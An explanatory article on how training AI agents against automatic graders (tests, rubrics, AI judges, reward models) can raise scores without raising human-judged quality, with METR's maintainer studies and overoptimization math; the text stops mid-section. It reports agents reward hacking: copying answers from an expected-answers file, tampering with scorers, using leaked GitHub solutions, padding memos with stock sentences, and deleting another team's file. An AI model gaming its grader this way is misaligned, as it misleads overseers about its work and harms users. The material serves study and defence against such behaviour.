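# Training AI agents against automatic graders: when scores rise but human-judged quality does not, and what grader ensembles and held-out tests catch

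## What is an automatic grader, and what can its score fail to show?

An automatic grader is any procedure that scores an AI model's output without a person examining it. It may be a suite of software tests, a checklist, or a second AI model instructed to mark the work. Developers use graders to measure how good a model is and to train it, by adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They now also use this form of reinforcement learning to train AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser.

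The policy is the model being trained, and the training grader is the grader that supplies its reward. The developer wants work that qualified people find good when they examine it (human-judged quality). The grader's score is called a proxy score because it stands in for that quality, but it can rise without the work getting better. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the purpose of the task, and overoptimization means training past the point where quality improves with the proxy score. Much of the controlled evidence on both comes from models that write a single answer, which are simpler than agents, and from experiments in which a stronger model replaces human raters. How to interpret a result therefore depends on what kind of system the researchers trained and who or what judged it.

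### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, describes a cycle in which the model attempts the same task several times and the grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

A common rule for the size of that shift is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a model that solves mathematics problems. The rule compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ has score $r_i$, its advantage is

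$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts to repair a bug, and the four versions pass 2, 4, 6 and 8 of ten tests. The scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training makes the last two attempts more likely and the first two less likely, with the strongest effect on the best and worst. In the basic version, every word fragment in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in the best attempt as much as the line that fixed the bug.

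If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025) links this problem to tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. OpenAI's guide warns that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve this way.

The formula also has no term for quality. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the advantage as depending only on the reward function's output. If the attempt with eight passes earned them by recognising the tests and returning the expected values, its advantage is still +1.34. The full training objective adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but that penalty measures distance from the copy, not the quality of the work.

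### Four kinds of grader

Tests run code to check the agent's output or the environment it acted in. For a coding agent, the grader runs a test suite on the modified software. For a customer-service agent, it can compare the database after the conversation with the correct final state. These checks take few resources to run, are repeatable, and rely on facts rather than the agent's account of them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out in *Veritas* (2026) that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking, but only the database shows whether it did.

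Tests miss whatever their author left out. For example, a reward for a correct final answer doesn't measure the reasoning behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) gives this gap as one reason to add other graders. Tests can also give wrong results for what they do cover. Zhang and colleagues recount how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) built from real software bugs. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions. A cleaned-up version kept 500 tasks, but a later audit found that 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

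A rubric is a weighted list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. In an invented example, an agent must write a purchasing manager a memo comparing three suppliers, and the rubric has three criteria.

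| Criterion | Weight | Memo meets it? |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct total cost for each supplier | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains the main risk of each supplier | 0.7 | No |
| Includes a summary table | 0.3 | Yes |

The memo scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. The weights are those Gunjal and colleagues assigned to essential, important and optional criteria. They also show that a pass-or-fail test is the same formula with a single criterion of weight 1. They write criteria for faults in positive form ("avoids misinformation"). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead allows negative weights and gives credit when the output avoids the fault. Under either convention, a memo that recommends the wrong supplier loses no points unless a criterion covers the recommendation.

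Somebody or something still has to decide whether the memo explains the main risk. Usually this is a judge, a language model used as a grader. A judge can apply a rubric or rate an answer from 1 to 10 without one. It can grade open-ended work that no test could cover, but only from the material the developer gives it, so developers of agents that produce spreadsheets and slides have to choose what to show it. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge that reads only the record of the agent's actions, one that reads text extracted from the finished files, and agentic judges that inspect the files themselves. Investment bankers had ruled on 2,464 criteria across 24 banking tasks and found 66.3% of them met, so a grader that approved everything would have been right two times in three. The researchers therefore scored how well each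 grader identified *unmet* criteria, using F1, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms. Their own file-opening judge scored 0.864. The best existing grader scored 0.852 but cost five times as much, so the new judge's main advantage on this dataset was its lower price.

A judge can be consistent and still wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service episodes with airline and retail agents, without training the agents. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with a check of the final database only 56.2% of the time. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation against company policy, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. Human annotators confirmed eleven episodes with forbidden changes, and the judge passed ten or eleven of them, depending on what Im gave it to read. A simple rule caught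 all eleven by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The rule needed the benchmark's answer key, which a deployed service would not have.

*OpenComputer* (2026) reports a milder gap for agents that operate desktop software. A programmed check matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge matched them on 95, partly because it saw only a narrow window of the terminal. Judges also have biases. According to *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), they are sensitive to the position and length of an answer and tend to favour text they wrote themselves. The paper adds that models lose track of evidence in the middle of long records.

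The remaining kind is the learned reward model, a network trained to assign scores, typically from comparisons between two outputs for the same question. No one has to write criteria, because the network infers them from the preferences in its training data. It also picks up incidental patterns in those data, among which Gunjal and colleagues list response length, formatting quirks and the biases of individual annotators. Because the output is a single number, it is harder for a developer to work out which criteria or incidental patterns produced it.

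### Three questions behind one number

Suppose the developer of the supplier-memo agent reports that training raised its average score from 0.55 to 0.80. A reader might want to know whether the gain holds on new tasks, whether it holds under a different grader, and whether people find the memos better. The reader usually can't tell from one benchmark score which of these is true.

Suppose that before training, 60% of memos state the costs correctly, half explain the risks and half include a table. The average score is (0.60 + 0.35 + 0.15) / 2.0 = 0.55. During training, the policy learns to add a "Risks" heading followed by a stock sentence for each supplier about possible delivery delays. The judge accepts this as an explanation of the main risk. By the end, every memo has the stock sentences and a table, but the costs are right no more often than before. The developer then compares the old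 and new versions of the policy on 100 new tasks about suppliers that never appeared in training.

| Check on 100 new tasks (invented figures) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, training grader | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Average score, grader that checks each risk against the supplier's records | 0.55 | 0.485 |
| Purchasing managers prefer this version | 65 memos | 35 memos |

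The gain persists on new tasks. They would have exposed a policy that had memorised particular answers, but this one learned to add a stock sentence about delays, which fits any supplier and still earns credit from the old grader. The stricter grader finds a real account of the risks in only 10% of the new memos, so its average comes to (0.60 + 0.07 + 0.30) / 2.0 = 0.485. The managers, who have to choose a supplier, mostly prefer the old memos.

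The same confusion can arise with real training tools. OpenAI's platform calculates the validation score on tasks outside the training set but with the same grader, and keeps the three checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) that score highest. The guide warns that high scores may reflect overfitting or reward hacking, and tells developers to inspect the model's behaviour before they deploy it. Its companion, OpenAI's *Graders*, says a model that has hacked its grader scores highly with model graders but poorly with human experts.

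Published results should be read the same way. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write single answers, using another model, gpt-4o-mini, as the judge. Training with their rubric rewards raised scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, by up to a relative 31% over training with plain 1-to-10 ratings. These tasks and rubrics were new to the model, but gpt-4o-mini was still the judge. Scores also rose by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that the improvement does not depend on the judge, because the correct options are known in advance. No people rated the trained model's answers for either result.

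A poor score from a different grader is not conclusive either, because that grader makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, describes a flight-booking task that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 officially failed after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The same model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive set-up. The guide treats expert human review as the gold standard but calls it slow and expensive, which is why developers try more automatic graders first.

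### Prevention and detection

A grader ensemble combines the verdicts of several graders into one score using a fixed rule. If one grader gives a memo 0.8 and another gives it 0.3, the ensemble's score is 0.55 if the rule takes the average and 0.3 if it takes the minimum. OpenAI's tools allow both, and Anthropic describes weighted totals as well as schemes in which every grader must pass the work. A held-out test is a set of tasks, or a whole benchmark, that the developer doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions. OpenAI's validation set is not a held-out test because it determines which checkpoints are kept. OpenAI's guide separately suggests pausing a run to try a checkpoint on a held-out set.

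An ensemble that supplies the reward is used for prevention, because a trick that fools one grader may not fool the others and so should earn less reward. Graders that supply no reward and only examine the trained policy are used for detection. A grader kept back in this way is a held-out grader, and a held-out ensemble, usually of judges from different developers, is a reference panel. For instance, Mahmoud and colleagues used one judge to train models that write single medical and scientific answers, and kept a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation only. Held-out tests are by definition used for detection, because tasks that feed the reward are training tasks.

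Matt MacDermott's 2025 essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical argument that a good grader is more useful for checking finished models than for training them. The essay concerns tests for whether an AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues what its developers intend, but the arithmetic applies to any test that makes errors. Suppose that 10 of every 100 training runs produce a good model, and that a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer runs the test only at the end and discards the failures, 9 good models and 9 bad ones pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being good. Now suppose the developer trains against the test instead, and that a bad model needs only a small change to pass it. Training will tend to find that change, so nearly every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is good stays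 near 10%.

The contrast is this sharp only under the essay's assumptions. MacDermott concedes that developers do not discard and retrain at random, but use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next. This still puts some optimization pressure on the validation measure, although he thinks far less than training on it directly would. Validation also tells developers less when good models are rare. If 1% of models are good and good models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is good to about 2%. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to treating training measures and validation measures as separate categories, because ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of what developers want, and some of these are more useful in the reward than held back for validation.

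MacDermott rejects training against a misalignment detector and recommends keeping it for validation. A developer can still train against some graders to prevent reward hacking, but what it can measure afterward depends on which graders it left out of training. With five good graders, it has to decide how many to use in the reward and how many to hold out. Prevention also may not last. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that careful grader design suppressed reward hacking in coding agents, but concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows more capable. That conclusion also applies to an ensemble that never changes, because it too is a fixed reward function.

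## How often does agents' work pass the automatic test and fail with human reviewers?

Open-source software offers the clearest measurement of the gap between automatic grades and human judgment. Each project's maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the shared code, so researchers can compare test results with the decisions that count in practice. The studies in this section examined finished agents, most of them coding agents, and did not train any models.

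### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of patches (proposed code changes) that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version of the SWE-bench benchmark. The agents ran on five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 of the patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The others maintain Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the reviewed patches. METR included the 31 that had failed to look for good work that the tests reject.

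The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it. The projects' usual automatic checks would not run on old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This favours the agents, since a real project would normally want tests.

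Maintainers are inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't always mean a bad patch. To estimate how much this matters, METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human one:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{share of the model's patches that maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

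The correction raises a model's acceptance rate from 34% to 50%, for example. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected. Averaged over the five models, test scores exceeded maintainers' acceptance rates by 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it.

| | Pass the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| AI patches | 58% | 23% |
| AI patches, as a share of the human rate | 58% | 33% |

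Maintainers would thus merge about 40% of the AI patches that pass the tests, or 58% after the correction. METR says that roughly half of test-passing patches fall short even after the correction, which is slightly more than the 42% these averages imply.

The correction rests on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which are part of their projects' history, and that would inflate both the 68% and the corrected gap. Still, the result was similar under a more forgiving measure. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches got at least 80% of the way. When METR counted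 every patch that reached 80% as a success, the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's figure could reflect either the project or a strict maintainer.

### Why maintainers said no

The maintainer recorded a main reason for each rejection. A patch could fail on core functionality, by not fixing the bug or by introducing a new one. It could break other code in the project. Or it could work but have poor code quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

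Patches failed for different reasons from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. The acceptance rate barely rose with Claude 4 Opus, although many patches now had only quality faults where earlier ones had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in quality.

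Sixty-one of GPT-5's patches passed the tests, about as many as for Claude 4 Opus (60) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (63), but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks and METR had to extrapolate, but METR considers it well supported that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

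METR's study undermines the inference that an agent that passes 60% of the benchmark would resolve 60% of real issues. METR says this doesn't show that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better prompting might remove many of the quality faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

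### An earlier and harsher result

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, reports a smaller study in which reviewers accepted none of the agent's work. The study tested an early-2025 agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic set-up with tools for running code and editing files. The agent attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

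One task asked for a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. Its 26 tests run the function on various inputs and compare the results with the right answers, but they don't measure the quality of the documentation. Across all 18 tasks, the agent's work passed the developers' tests, which the agent never saw, in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

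METR staff then examined 15 of the patches by hand, including four that had passed the automatic tests. None was fit to merge without changes. The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Among 11 patches that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
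| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

In this tiny sample, patches that passed had about as many faults outside core functionality as patches that failed, so a pass was some evidence that the code worked but almost no evidence about the rest. Every patch had at least three of the five kinds of fault. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developer had taken for the whole task. These rough estimates came from METR's staff, who do not maintain the projects.

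The rise in the share of passing patches that reviewers accepted, from none in 2025 to roughly 40% in 2026, is not good evidence of a year's progress. Both studies included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 2026 tasks were much smaller, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. The 2025 reviewers also counted inadequate tests as a failure, which was enough on its own to rule out all four patches that had passed the automatic test. The 2026 maintainers were told to ignore inadequate tests.

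Both projects in the 2025 study also have hundreds of contributors and high standards for documentation and formatting. A developer writing a script for private use might have accepted some of the same patches.

### Research papers

Code can be checked with tests, but there is no agreed automatic check for open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another way of grading it, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade what it produces. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the problem.

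The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. They did the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented machines. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1. One agent tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no working signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called "a huge leap".

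Some automatic graders disagreed with the authors more than others. The agents could call on a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, though it mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the authors rejected outright. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. The AI reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms but mixed the damning ones with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

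Kirgis and colleagues point out that their data can't show whether the stricter AI reviewer is a decent grader of research. Neither paper was good, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

The authors who served as reviewers scored only two papers. The project had five runs, but two were pilots whose output the team thought too weak to send for review, and the fifth repeated one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions by their own methods. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Two of them call the findings tentative in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and say they would like the core team to include people who disagree with them next time. The results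 are best treated as two careful case studies, which are too few to give a failure rate.

### Graders that fail good work

Automatic graders also sometimes reject good work. METR checked the 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests and found wrongly rejected work on only one task. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid solutions, so we can infer little about other benchmarks from the low rate there.

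*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes worse cases in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary desktop software. The researchers work for Scale AI, which builds its own graders and so has some interest in finding faults in others. One task asks the agent to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that succeeds by a slightly different route, or with a small difference in formatting, gets zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. Another task asks the agent to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader makes a single all-or-nothing comparison with a reference file at the end. On the public leaderboard, one of the strongest models scores 0 on this task and two weaker models score 1.

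These are only two tasks, and Shi and colleagues give no rate for the whole benchmark. They do show why an average score can hide a grader's errors. If a grader wrongly passes 10 of 100 outputs and wrongly fails 10 others, its average will match the human average exactly, even though it misjudged 20 outputs. If the wrong failures fall mainly on one model, perhaps because that model solves tasks in unusual ways, the ranking of models will also be wrong. METR's 24-point figure is a net difference of this kind, and it is informative mainly because the errors in that study were so heavily in one direction.

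AI judges can also fail good work when part of it doesn't reach them. When Shi and colleagues gave an AI judge a financial memo known to be perfect, the memo scored 0.5 because the software that prepared it for grading had dropped the charts. Adding a vision model to read the charts raised the score to 0.98.

The same researchers found that programs written by coding models to check office documents were extremely lenient. Every program had passed the usual sanity check of giving full marks to a correct reference answer. For 38 tasks, the team then corrupted the most important number in each document. All 38 documents still passed. In 25 cases the program missed the change and gave a perfect score. In the other 13 it detected the change, but the number was one item in a weighted average, and the total fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. A supplier memo with the wrong total cost could pass a long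 rubric this way. Shi and colleagues recommend making the correctness of such facts a condition of passing, and keeping the weighted average for everything else.

### Poor work and cheating

The agent need not have cheated in any of these cases. A clumsy patch that fixes the bug and passes the tests is an honest attempt that falls short of a standard the tests didn't cover. Cheating depends on how the agent got its result. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the concern as a model pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

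METR excluded several of its August 2025 runs because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. It checked the rest for code written specially to satisfy the tests, and the gap it reports is what remained after these steps. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more attractive. If anything, the agents abandoned their more marketable claims too readily.

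In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software builds, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

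The rates vary widely. Gray Swan reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal's highest reported rate is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan calls the measure "reward hacking", although the test uses finished models and does not train them.

A low cheating rate is little evidence of quality. Astra's 0.8% counts only cheating, so an expert might still not be satisfied with the other 99.2% of its work. Work produced by cheating can also look good to a reviewer. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that had to write two financial risk reports and copied them word for word from the file of expected answers. The reports looked perfect, and a human reviewer who saw only the reports would probably have approved them. The copying was visible only in the record of the agent's actions.

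### Did training cause the gap?

These studies compare automatic graders' verdicts with human reviewers' at a single point in time, so they can't show how the gap arose. METR suggested in August 2025 that training might be part of the reason, because agents trained on automatically scored tasks may improve more at what the scores measure than at the rest of the job.

The closest thing to a check on this hypothesis is the trend across the five models in the March 2026 study. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, as expected if the hypothesis is right. But with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the difference was reversed. METR treats the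 trend as weak evidence.

Even a firmer trend would not show what caused it, because successive models differ in size, data and much else besides the rewards used in training. Part of the gap also comes from the tests themselves, since a test suite that doesn't check documentation will pass badly documented code whoever wrote it. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to take several checkpoints of one policy trained against a known grader and have people rate the work from each without knowing which checkpoint came later.

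## Why does training against a fixed grader widen the gap?

The score that a grader gives an output is the output's quality plus the grader's error:

$$S = Q + E$$

An output can score highly because it is good or because the grader overrates it, so training to raise the score tends to increase both quality and overrating. The gap between score and quality can therefore widen even if the agent never cheats and its work is still improving. Whether the work eventually gets worse depends on what kind of errors the grader makes.

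### Choosing the best of 100 attempts

The simplest way to optimize against a grader is best-of-n selection, in which a model makes n attempts at a task and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. No weights change, so the effect of the grader's errors is easy to calculate. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning attempt has an average score of 2.508 × 1.414, or about 3.55.

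Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove how much of such a score is quality. When both means are zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

The fraction here is one half, so the winner's average quality is about 1.77 and the other 1.77 of its score is error. A perfect grader would have found an attempt with an average quality of 2.51. Selecting with the noisy grader therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain, and the winner's average score is twice its average quality. With 10,000 attempts, the average score rises to 5.45 and quality to 2.72. Under these assumptions, more selection always improves quality on average, so this kind of noise slows improvement and widens the gap but can't cause a decline.

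### What makes quality fall

Quality can stop improving if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the ordinary average as the score required for selection rises. This happens because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error, which is unrelated to quality. The paper also proves that quality keeps rising if the errors are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit.

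A bug in the grader can have a similar effect. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 crashes the grader from the previous example and makes it record a random score between 100 and 1,000.

| Attempts | Average score, no bug | Average quality, no bug | Average quality, with bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

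The bug rarely matters with 10 attempts, but with 10,000, at least one almost certainly crashes the grader and is selected regardless of its quality. Attempts that crash the grader are of average quality, so the selected attempt is, on average, no better or worse than one picked at random.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two learned reward models. The distributions mostly looked normal, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure. Rubric scores and test pass rates are bounded, so for many agents, quality more likely declines because it trades off against the scored feature.

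Suppose the agent that writes memos about suppliers has room for ten paragraphs in each memo. The judge gives 1 point for each paragraph on costs and 2 for each paragraph on risks. To the purchasing manager, a cost paragraph is worth 3 and a risk paragraph 1.

| Memo (invented figures) | Cost paragraphs | Risk paragraphs | Score | Value to manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
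| After filling the empty space | 3 | 7 | 17 | 16 |
| After replacing the cost paragraphs | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

While the memo has empty space, adding risk paragraphs raises both its score and its value. Once the memo is full, the policy can raise the score only by replacing a cost paragraph with a risk paragraph, which gains 1 point but loses 2 units of value. The final memo has the highest score but is worse than the original. An agent can face the same trade-off with its time or number of steps.

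Normal distributions can also produce a decline if the grader's errors differ between right and wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models right answers as having scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers as having scores with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, as they might if some wrong answers are obvious and others look convincing. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Setting this equal for the two groups gives the number of attempts at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

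$$n^{\star} = e^{z^2/2}, \qquad z = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

Suppose right answers score 1.5 points higher on average than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Then $z$ is 3 and $n^{\star}$ is $e^{4.5}$, or about 90. This is an approximate crossover, not the exact peak in accuracy.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point after which further selection lowers true quality. It proves that, under certain regularity conditions, stronger selection either always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a single point and then hurts.

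### When people rated the results

Training can widen the gap further than selection can. Best-of-n can only return outputs that the original model produced. Reinforcement learning changes the model and samples new attempts from the changed version, so an output that was once too rare to appear in any sample can become the usual one.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how training against a fixed grader affects human-judged quality. It comes close to the experiment missing from METR's comparison of finished agents, because it used policies trained to different degrees against a known grader. The policies wrote single summaries of Reddit posts, and the grader was a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. The researchers trained several policies against an early version of this reward model, varying the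 penalty for drifting from the starting model, and asked human labellers to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people.

With light optimization, the labellers found that the summaries improved. With more, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their actual preference fell as the predicted preference rose. The researchers published eight summaries from a heavily over-optimized model. One, which should have said that a 28-year-old man in San Jose wanted to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and goes on to complain about a "policy". All eight contain the word "pls", and six contain "stubbornly", although the posts range from a broken fridge to a colleague who watches Netflix all day. The model had learned a style that earned a high score for almost any post.

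The reward model was still useful. After a correction for length, labellers preferred summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which the researchers had trained more moderately, to human-written ones about 65% of the time. The correction was needed partly because the reward model tended to give longer text higher scores. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the large reward model scored the better version higher in roughly two-thirds of cases, while human evaluators preferred it in about three-quarters.

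### Gao's two curves

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained policies to write single answers to general instructions, optimizing each policy against one of the smaller reward models and measuring the results with the gold model.

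They measured the amount of optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original policy produces output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimization. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. For best-of-n selection it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.62 for the best of 100. Gao's formulas use the square root as the distance, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, which is 1.90 for the best of 100.

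The gold score, measured relative to the starting policy, followed one curve for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower the curve. Each curve has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which also depend on the reward model.

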